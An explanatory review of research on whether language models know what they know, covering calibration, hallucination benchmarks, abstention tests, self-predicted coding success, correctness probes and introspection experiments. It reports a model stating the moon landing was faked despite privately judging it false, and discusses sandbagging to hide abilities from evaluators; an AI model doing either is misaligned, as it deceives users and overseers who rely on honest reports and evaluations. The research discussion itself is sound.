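P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate, made before it proposes an answer, of how likely it is to answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question many times, counted the share of right answers, and trained it to predict that share from the question alone. P(IK) rose, as it should, when the prompt included a document with the relevant facts. The predictions were good on the kinds of question covered in training. On other kinds they still separated easy questions from hard ones to some extent, but they were poorly calibrated. So the ability to predict one's own success is partly a learned skill, and it can fail to transfer to new kinds of question.

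Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the models' probabilities too extreme, as it later did with GPT-4. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected this by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens all of a model's probabilities by the same rule. The probabilities had therefore kept much of their information about which answers were likely to be right.

Most recent studies ask the model to write down a number instead. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Outsiders cannot see the token probabilities of some commercial models, including Claude, and earlier work suggests that written estimates can be better calibrated than token probabilities after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

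### Right answers, wrong answers and refusals in 2026

Other tests count how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined, without asking for a numerical confidence rating. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The model cannot look anything up. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

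When the test came out in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it. On the company's later leaderboards, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33, and then GPT-6 Astra led with 44. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67.

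The published accuracy and net scores are enough to estimate how often a model was wrong. The hallucination rate in the last column is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right.

| Model, at its highest setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, older questions | 67% | about 24% | about 9% | 43 | about 73% |
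| Claude Fable 5.2, newer questions | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | 67 | about 57% |

The question sets differ, so the comparison is rough. But both models declined or half-answered about the same share of questions, which suggests that Fable 5.2 scores higher mainly because it knows more. When it does not have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. Its predecessor, Fable 5, had a similar profile, ranking first for accuracy and 15th for avoiding wrong answers, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

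Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so a leading developer can train a model to decline most of the questions it would get wrong. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate, 8%. A low rate is good evidence of self-knowledge only in a model that also answers many questions correctly.

Anthropic ran the published part of the test on Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and had about the same net score, 57 on the scale used above. Artificial Analysis had given Fable 5.1 only 43. This difference may come from the choice of questions, or from Fable's safeguards, which pass some questions to a weaker model. Training on the published questions probably doesn't explain it, because Artificial Analysis found that scores on published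 and secret questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

A false statement is not always a sign of ignorance, either. In another test, Anthropic first established what a model believes and then pressured it to say something else. For example, Mythos 5.1 sometimes wrote that the moon landing was faked, although it recognised in its private reasoning that this was false. It followed the instruction partly because it judged that the falsehood would do little harm.

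### Flawed questions and questions beyond a model's ability

A model may be unable to answer because the question leaves something out, in which case it should ask the user for the missing information. It may also be unable to answer because it is not good enough, in which case it should look the answer up or pass the question on. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models can tell these two cases apart. Earlier tests, such as AbstentionBench (2025), classify questions by what is wrong with them.

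UA-Bench has more than 3,500 questions from six existing collections. Some are answerable but hard, such as olympiad mathematics problems. Others in this group normally require a web search, but the models had to answer without one. The remaining questions have no definite answer. For example, one problem says that Marissa makes ¾ as many pounds of chocolates in an hour as Ruiz makes in two, and asks for their total over 12 hours without giving either person's rate. The model must reason step by step and then give an answer, label the question as flawed, or label it as beyond its ability. An answerable question counts as beyond a model's ability if that model answers it incorrectly or not at all, so these questions differ from model to model.

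The researchers scored each label with an F1 score, which combines two shares. Suppose a model fails 100 answerable questions and labels 30 of them as beyond its ability, but also puts that label on 10 of 100 flawed questions. It has found 30% of its failures, and 30 of the 40 labels, or 75%, are right. The F1 score is

2 × 0.75 × 0.30 / (0.75 + 0.30) = 0.43

or 43 on the scale in the table. When the two groups differ in size, the researchers adjust the counts as if they were equal.

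| Model | Maths: right answers | Maths: flawed questions (F1) | Maths: own limits (F1) | Knowledge: flawed questions (F1) | Knowledge: own limits (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.1% | 82.3 | 80.6 | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.5% | 82.5 | 86.6 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.8% | 57.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.6% | 60.2 | 89.5 | 69.8 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary version | 78.9% | 70.4 | 84.8 | 73.2 | 53.2 |
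| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 80.0% | 68.1 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 40.5 |

Gemini 3 Flash got the most questions right in both fields but was among the worse models in the table at recognising which knowledge questions were beyond it. Ren and colleagues conclude that accuracy and this kind of self-knowledge do not reliably go together. Their description of the models as reasonably good at spotting flawed questions is too generous for the knowledge questions. Thirteen of the 18 models scored between 66 and 75 on these, and a model that labelled every question as flawed would score 67, because it would find all the flawed ones and be right half the time.

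The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B never labelled a maths problem that it had failed as beyond its ability. Ren and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning teaches a model to treat problems as solvable, so when it fails, it labels the question as flawed. The score of 0 is not enough to establish this, since a model that only gave wrong answers would also get 0. Reasoning models did not always do worse. GPT-5 mini, also a reasoning model, had the best score for recognising its own limits in mathematics, and the reasoning version of the smaller Qwen3-32B did better than the ordinary version on knowledge questions (65.0 against 55.2), though worse on mathematics.

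In some clear cases, however, models faulted the question. One question was which joke somebody removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008. The page's history gives a definite answer, but models that did not know it often called the question vague or unverifiable. Models made the opposite mistake with Marissa's chocolates, introducing symbols for the missing rates and then reporting that they could not work them out. Some of the benchmark's labels are also debatable. It classes "What do people who are born deaf hear when they think?" as having no objective answer, although one could ask deaf people.

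The researchers then trained two small models on 5,000 synthetic maths problems, some too hard and others missing a condition. A right answer or a correct label earned 1 point, admitting inability on a solvable problem earned 0, and anything else lost 1. For Qwen3-4B, the score for recognising its own limits rose from 23.3 to 53.5 in mathematics and from 7.6 to 20.7 on knowledge questions, which the training did not include. Its accuracy did not fall. Ordinary reinforcement learning on answerable problems barely changed its accuracy in mathematics, but lowered its score for recognising its limits there from 23.3 to 13.3 and its score for flawed maths questions from 68.6 to 21.4. This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument that rewarding only right answers makes models guess, though the two kinds of training also used different problems.

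### Confidence before a coding task

Someone deciding whether to give a model a task needs to estimate beforehand how likely it is to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested models' own estimates in three experiments. In the first, they showed models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench collection. The prompt asked the model to estimate, as a percentage, its chance of succeeding in a single attempt, without solving the task. It warned that a later failure would be a very costly mistake. The model attempted the task in a separate conversation.

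Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could do (AUROC above 0.5). Newer and more capable models were generally no better. Among Claude models, though, overconfidence fell and AUROC appeared to rise with each step up in general ability. Most Claude models were still worse than several GPT and Llama models at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't.

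The researchers had to switch off extended reasoning in this experiment because a model could have solved the whole task in its reasoning before giving its estimate, which would then have been a judgement on finished work. The results therefore apply to models in a weaker form than most people use for programming.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure and whether they act on their estimates. Each model played a software contractor who received nine offers in a row. For each offer, it estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. An accepted contract earned $1 if the code passed every test and cost $1 if it did not. The model could see all earlier offers, its own code and the outcomes.

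If p is the chance of success, the expected profit from accepting is

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = (2p − 1) dollars

Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that p was exactly 50% overall, so accepting every contract earns nothing on average. A model that estimates its chance of success at 80% would instead predict earnings of 60 cents per contract, or $5.40 from nine. A model that perfectly predicted which tasks it could do would accept half the contracts and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

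To get this 50%, the researchers took 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. Nine offers, each solvable or not, can come in 2⁹ = 512 patterns, and they ran each pattern once. For two models released later, they replaced the tasks that did not fit these two groups. This design limits what the experiment can show about self-knowledge. Because every model could solve the same tasks, a model could succeed by judging how hard a task is for language models in general, without knowing anything particular about itself.

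GPT-4.1's estimates and the share of contracts it accepted hardly changed over the nine offers, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates only a little but accepted far fewer contracts, reaching the ideal share of one half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more as they gained experience. Their ability to tell feasible tasks from impossible ones improved only slightly, if at all, but declining more contracts was enough to raise profits, because the contracts a model declined were more often ones it would have failed. For example, a model that accepts the half it is most confident about and succeeds on 65% of those earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 15 cents per offer, without getting any better at telling the tasks apart.

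At the ninth offer, all the models still expected to succeed more than half the time. This is partly justified, because eight outcomes are not much evidence. Suppose a model starts with an estimate of 80%, held as firmly as if it had already had eight successes in ten tries. After four more successes and four failures, its estimate should be 12 out of 18, or 67%. A model also gets results only for the contracts it accepts, so one that chooses well succeeds on more than half of them. Neither point justifies how little GPT-4.1 reacted to its failures.

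The models' decisions mostly fitted their stated estimates. For each level of profit so far, the researchers found the estimate above which a model accepted, and this threshold correctly predicted nearly all its choices. It also shows how much a model dislikes losses. At the threshold the model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

where w is its profit so far and u(w) is how much it values having that profit. For example, take a model that has made no money yet and accepts only above 70%. If having nothing is worth 0 and having $1 is worth 1, then owing $1 must be worth −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so a loss counts more than twice as much as a gain. All the models were cautious in this way, though most were less so once they had lost more than about $2. Their main problem was that they made sensible choices on the basis of inflated estimates.

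Barkan and colleagues take this consistency as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. The format weakens that inference because the model had to write its estimate and then its decision on the same line. A model that just matched its decision to the number it had written would look equally rational. The prompt also told the model to decline any contract it was not confident about, so some of its caution may come from following that instruction.

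### Confidence during longer tasks

People often get a better idea of whether they can finish a job once they have started. The third experiment tested whether this is also true of models, using the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Ten OpenAI and Claude models, some with reasoning switched on, could make up to 70 tool calls per task, for example to run a command. They estimated their chance of success after each call and again after submitting their work. They were told in the prompt that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task.

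Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models worked, but for most models they did not. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, was the only one to become substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, gave estimates that distinguished success from failure significantly better after finishing a task than after their first tool call. The reasoning models did no better than the others and sometimes did worse.

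The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting point. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so a gap opened between the two and then closed. These models seem to have treated the work they had done as evidence of success, even when it was wrong. Several of them distinguished successes from failures significantly better when they reviewed their submissions, so a user may do well to ask for a separate review at the end instead of relying on progress reports.

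Overconfidence may help with a problem that worries safety researchers, by making it harder for a model to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test to hide its abilities. To hit a chosen score, a model must know which questions it can answer. Suppose it can solve 60 questions out of 100, believes it can solve 90, and wants to score 45. If it tries on only 45 of those 90, it will get about 30 right. Barkan and colleagues think such undershooting would probably be detectable in the models they tested, but they warn that calibration could improve quickly.

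### Newer models and repeated attempts

The newest models in those experiments are GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked newer models for the same kind of estimate before they began command-line tasks. All of them were overconfident. The table shows how far the predicted success rate exceeded the actual one, in percentage points.

| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
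|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

GLM-5.2, much the largest of the three, was the least overconfident. Size does not fully explain the differences, though, since the other two models have about 9 billion parameters each and differ by 16 or 17 points. All the models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

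Part of a model's success at such predictions may come from recognising hard tasks rather than from knowing how well it is progressing. Having the model attempt the same task several times can separate the two, by showing whether it is more confident in the attempts that succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) made this comparison with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and older model, on household tasks in a text-based game. In the first few steps, the model's confidence distinguished well between tasks it usually completed and tasks it usually failed, with an AUROC of 0.825. Between attempts at the same task, the AUROC was only 0.606, with a margin of error that extended almost down to 0.5, the level of chance. Over whole attempts it was 0.651, while counting the steps taken so far gave 0.750, presumably because a long attempt is usually a failing one. In a small check with the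 randomness in its output turned off, the model gave its confidence as exactly 50% before starting every task.

This does not show that larger models have the same weakness. But Barkan and colleagues compared confidence across different tasks, so the discrimination they found may also have come largely from judging how difficult each task was.

### Inferring confidence from choices

When a model gives its confidence as a percentage, it may only be imitating the way people talk about doubt. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, Ackerman therefore inferred the models' confidence from their behaviour instead of asking for percentages.

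In the Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of questions by itself. Later it sees them again and can either answer each one or delegate it to a teammate, whose ability it can judge from a record of earlier answers. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. Suppose the model and its teammate would each get 60 of 100 questions right. Delegating at random would still give the team about 60 right answers. If the model delegated exactly the 40 questions it would get wrong, and the teammate got 60% of those right, the team would get 84.

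Eight of the 11 models improved their team's score on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. People might expect the reverse, since they can usually tell more easily whether they know a fact than whether they can solve a problem. Ackerman rewrote each set in the other's format and found that format explained much of the difference. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when given answer options, and many did worse on the science questions without options.

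A model can also recognise its weak spots and still gain nothing, because it delegates too often or too rarely. A better measure is the correlation between its decision to answer and whether it had been right the first time. By this measure, most models had significant self-knowledge on every kind of question, but the highest correlation was 0.32. For a model that was right on half of the questions and delegated half, a correlation of 0.32 would mean making the right choice on 66 of 100, compared with 50 by tossing a coin. Some of the correlation came from surface cues such as the length of the question. After Ackerman allowed for several of these cues, five models, including GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Claude Sonnet 4, still had a significant effect on all four sets.

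GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered too many questions themselves, while Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too many, so the models were not all overconfident in their choices. They behaved much the same when they had no teammate and could only answer or pass, so misjudging the teammate was probably not the cause. A model's tendency to answer and the confidence it states as a percentage may therefore need separate tests.

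The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman showed the model a multiple-choice question it had answered earlier, without showing its answer, and told it, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. A model that can work out what it would have said can avoid saying it again. For comparison, in other runs Ackerman told the model that its answer had been lost in transmission and asked it to choose again, to measure how often its answers change for no particular reason.

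Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, and this effect tended to be stronger in newer and larger models. In the four models whose probabilities Ackerman could see, the new answer was the model's original second choice in 44% to 73% of changes, depending on the model and the questions, compared with 33% for a random pick from the other three options. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 also spread their probabilities more evenly than before, possibly as a way of making a repeat less likely. Ackerman concludes that the models had limited success and that all but one may have used some substitute for anticipating their own answers. The newest models in these games date from 2025.

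### Effort, ability and other ratings

Confidence may also be the wrong thing to ask about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues took other questions from psychological research on how people assess a situation. After a model completed a task, they asked it to rate from 1 to 10 how much effort the task took, how well it understood the task and how capable it was of doing it. They also asked how pleasant the task was, how it affected the model's self-esteem, how relevant it was to the model's goals and, last, how confident the model was. They tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 38 tasks ranging from chess puzzles to moral judgements.

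Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than ratings of confidence did. With the best single rating, the AUROC was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average than with confidence alone. This exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because a user doesn't know in advance which of the seven ratings will be best, and the best of several noisy measures scores well partly by luck. Effort tended to be the most useful rating for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence tended to be the most useful for recalling facts. Ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and goals were nearly useless by themselves.

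Averaging all the ratings gave worse predictions than confidence alone. A statistical model that learned from past results how to weight the ratings raised the AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.11 for commercial models and 0.11 to 0.17 for open ones. The gains were larger on hard tasks. A company with records of a model's successes and failures could use this method. Effort ratings were also less optimistic than confidence ratings, possibly because developers train models to sound sure of their answers, and a model can call a task laborious without admitting a mistake.

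Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not claim that a model feels effort or observes its own workings. A high rating might reflect how hard the question looks or how long the answer was, both of which another reader could also judge.

### Comparison with people

People are often overconfident too, so the models' errors are hard to judge without a human score on the same test. Barkan and colleagues describe two studies from 2025 that compare models with people. Trent Cash and colleagues asked both to predict their results on trivia questions and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures, and to judge those results afterwards. The models' judgements were usually about as accurate as people's or better, and the models' AUROC scores were similar to those in the coding experiments. Chenjun Xu and colleagues compared models' estimates on multiple-choice questions with results from human psychology and found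 that the models' calibration depends less on the questions' difficulty than people's does.

In both studies, many models were more overconfident after answering than before. This fits what happened to the Sonnet models during long coding tasks. A model may treat its own answer as a reason for confidence.

Researchers interpret the comparison with humans differently. Liu and colleagues list the study by Cash and colleagues among those that found models still far from judging their confidence effectively, although the models in that study did about as well as people. Both descriptions can be true if people also judge their confidence poorly. Barkan and colleagues note that most people are badly calibrated but a small number are very well calibrated, and suggest comparing models with those few. They did not give their coding tasks to human programmers because it would have cost far more than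 asking people trivia questions, so they cannot say whether a person offered the nine contracts would have earned more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

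## Measuring internal states: whether a model has knowledge of itself that others lack

Some researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a text, instead of asking the model how sure it is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ask whether these numbers contain "privileged knowledge", meaning information about the model's correctness that an outside observer of the same question lacks.

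### How a probe predicts correctness

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to read something from activations. A researcher asks a model thousands of questions, marks the answers, and records the activations at the last token of each question, before the model has written anything. Each question becomes a list of numbers h, and the probe learns a weight for each number:

estimated chance of a right answer = σ(w · h + b)

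Here w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The probes that Ashuach and colleagues trained reached an AUROC of roughly 0.75 to 0.8 on new factual questions.

Such a result does not prove self-knowledge because, as with the coding contracts, the prediction may reflect only how hard a question is for models in general. To rule this out, researchers need to compare the model's predictions with an outsider's.

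Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Generalized Correctness Models*, first released in September 2025, using two large open models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They trained each model to predict both its own success and the other's on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. When the models could see Llama's answers, Qwen judged them better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the right answers. When they saw only the questions, they predicted Llama's success about equally well, with 77.6% accuracy for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen.

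That near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks because Llama got about 78% of the questions right, so always predicting "right" would have been about as accurate as either model. But the study found no advantage for self-prediction in its other tests either, and it showed that another model can judge a model's answers well when trained on good records. The researchers trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on the past successes and failures of eight models. When it judged Gemma3-27B's answers, its AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.707 for Gemma's own P(True). Training on Gemma's record alone gave 0.811, so the other models' records helped too.

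### Testing where models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that comparisons of this kind hide privileged knowledge, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose that models A and B answer 100 questions with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 50 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 30 |

A probe on B's activations might detect perfectly whether B will be right but contain no information about A. It would still correctly predict A's success on the 50 + 30 = 80 of 100 questions where both models are right or both are wrong. A probe on A's own activations with 80% accuracy would look no better, even if it had detected what A in particular remembers. The two probes can be distinguished on the 20 questions where only one model is right. On these, the probe on B is always wrong, a probe that detects only general difficulty can do no better than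 guess, and a probe that detects A's own memory can still succeed.

The researchers ran this test with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. They trained the probes on all kinds of question and selected the disagreements only for testing. Over the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. On questions where the models disagreed, those activations gave all three models a small but statistically significant advantage on all three collections of factual questions, but none in mathematics.

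The advantage on facts is usually reported as about 5%, which is the share of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score that the model's own probe closed. In a version of the test that also included a model with 32 billion parameters, using a model's own probe raised AUROC by only 0.015 to 0.034 for the three smaller models. It follows from the published figures that their own probes scored between roughly 0.5 and 0.6 on these questions, not much better than chance. The test also penalises outside probes for anything they detect about the other model's success. It is good evidence that some privileged knowledge exists, but a user who relied on an outside probe would lose little in ordinary use.

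The contrast between the subjects makes sense because whether a model remembers a minor footballer's birthplace depends on what that model read and retained, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on its structure, which any capable reader can see. The advantage on facts was absent in the early layers and grew from about a quarter of the way through the network, which is consistent with it coming from the retrieval of stored facts. The result for mathematics is less certain because one of the two collections had only 142 to 216 disagreements for each pair of models.

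### Known and unknown names

Ashuach and colleagues also tested what information the probes use. They reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained new probes on the model's activations for the reduced text. On factual questions, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance. Much of the signal therefore seems to be the model's familiarity with the names and topics in the question.

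*Do I Know This Entity?* (Javier Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) found directions in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made a model refuse questions about things it knew, and strengthening the "known" direction made it invent facts about things it didn't know.

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features, which suppress the default and let the model answer. When the researchers asked about an invented person, Michael Batkin, the default stayed active and Claude said it did not know who he was. When they artificially activated the "known entity" features, Claude said that Batkin played chess.

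The circuit can also fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default, but the model apparently could not recall any of his papers. The circuit responds to whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows a particular fact about it. This may also help explain why models invent references, which the theory about facts that occur only once does not cover.

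### Accuracy and consistency

If a model has some information about whether its answers are correct, training should be able to teach the model to use that information. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. Accuracy here means the probability that a model gives to the right option. Before training, the models' written confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of training. The second figure comes from a probe trained together with the model, so part of the improvement may be due to the change of method.

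The researchers then asked what the trained confidence was tracking. One candidate was accuracy. The other was output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's answers are, whether or not they are right:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and log M when all options are equally likely. Three imaginary models answering a question with four options show how the two can come apart:

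| Model | Right option | Three wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Has no idea | 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reliably wrong | 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

If confidence tracks how consistent a model's answers are, it distinguishes a model that knows the answer from one that is guessing, but it is just as high for a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer.

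The confidence that models were trained to give tracked their accuracy best on questions close to the training data. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some kinds of arithmetic and tested on a similar kind, its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. When it was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing, although it did worse than that on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option. Models trained on arithmetic also gave confidence that tracked consistency more closely than accuracy when they were tested on science or medicine.

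Self-knowledge can therefore fail to transfer to unfamiliar kinds of question, as Kadavath and colleagues had already found with P(IK). Consistency transfers because the model can estimate it for any question. But the difference is one of degree, since on science and medicine the correlation with consistency was on average only 0.12 higher than the correlation with accuracy.

Yax and colleagues argue that some errors may be undetectable from a model's internal state. Training text contains falsehoods, and a model that has firmly learned one may be in the same state as a model that has learned a truth. In the question about Alice's brothers and sisters, some models gave the same wrong answer nearly every time, so measuring consistency would not have revealed the error. People may have a similar weakness. In a 2021 experiment by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian, participants' confidence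 in what they had seen followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy. However, the models in the 2026 study answered without reasoning, and a model that works through a problem may find an error it would otherwise have missed.

### Training a model to state its consistency

Some researchers explicitly aim for a model's stated confidence to match the consistency of its answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), which classifies ways of measuring a model's uncertainty, calls stated confidence faithful when it does. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to be faithful in this sense.

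During training, the model answers each question several times and writes a confidence score beside every sentence. The algorithm compares each score with how well the sentence agrees with the other answers, and rewards a close match. It also gives smaller rewards for correct answers and ordinary calibration. The new element is a second judgement, in which the model estimates what share of its scores will turn out to be faithful. If an answer's scores are more faithful than average, the algorithm multiplies that part of its training signal by 1 + Z, where

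Z = 1 − (estimated share − actual share)²

A model that estimates 90% when the actual share is 60% gets Z = 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, while an exact estimate gets 1.

The researchers trained the models on 2,000 factual questions and tested them on ten collections, including mathematics. On a scale where 1 is perfect faithfulness, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. Without the second judgement, Llama reached 0.77 and Qwen fell slightly, to 0.51. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 0.61, even when prompted to express their doubts faithfully.

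The work by Yax and colleagues suggests that this training transfers so well because its target, the consistency of the model's answers, is available for any question. For the same reason, it gives limited protection against wrong answers. Under the main reward, a model that always makes the same mistake should state it confidently. After training, the average squared difference between Llama's consistency and its correctness was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that always assuming 50% would give. A user of the trained Llama would therefore learn how firmly it held an answer, but not much about whether the answer was correct. Qwen did better, with a difference of 0.19.

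### Noticing an injected concept

Probes show that activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model can report on its internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this at Anthropic by changing those states in Claude models and asking the models whether they noticed. To represent the concept "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the result to one layer's activations while the model answered a question about whether it detected an "injected thought".

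To succeed, the model had to say yes before the concept word appeared in its own text, and then name the concept. This order meant it could not work out the answer by reading what it had written. With injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same concepts did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general push towards "yes" does not explain the result.

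The model still usually failed. After an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the model was asked only whether anything was unusual, without an explanation of the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the concept.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) did so in Gemma 3 27B and examined how the ability arises. The open-model results in the table come from fairly weak injections.

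| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B, after pre-training only | about 40% | – | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, finished model | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same, with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The pre-trained model answered "yes" about equally often with and without an injection, so it could not detect injections. In another open model, whose developers had published every stage of training, the ability to detect them appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Later training may also hide this ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts. This would explain why removing the direction that produces refusals raised detection so much. The circuit resembles the one for familiar names, in that the model answers "no" by default unless features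 that respond to unusual activity suppress that answer.

Noticing an injected concept and identifying it seem to be separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model on 821 concepts and found no false alarms in 80 control runs, but the models often named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in the output probabilities of three open models, including Qwen2.5-72B, which almost never reported an injection in another study. Both results can be true, because an injection may make "yes" more likely without making it the most likely answer.

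That other study, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), is the main challenge to the idea that these models introspect. It points out that in Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in the same trials. The researchers added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had shown the original effect, often reported these as injections. Even when offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models could not tell the two cases apart. Their reports may therefore come from a general sensitivity to anything odd.

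Singh and colleagues also argue that accurate reports would not be enough to show introspection. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold could detect injections reliably, but nobody would say that it introspects. They would require evidence that the model has a representation of its own state, separate from the state itself. Lindsey accepts that the experiments do not demonstrate this directly. However, outsiders cannot run the new test on Opus 4.1. In another of Lindsey's experiments, that model could repeat a sentence accurately while also naming an unrelated concept injected over it, so Claude may distinguish its input from its internal state better than the open models do.

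### Internal signs of unfamiliar input

A general sensitivity to anything odd could still be useful if it responded to questions unlike the training data. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, looked for signs of unfamiliar input with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small selection of features, out of thousands, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. It should need more features for an unfamiliar text, or rebuild the activations less accurately. The researchers combined both signs in an "energy score":

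energy = (rebuilding error / typical error) + Σ zᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature is active on the training data. A feature active on 1% of the data therefore adds log 99, or about 4.6, per unit of strength, while one active half the time adds nothing.

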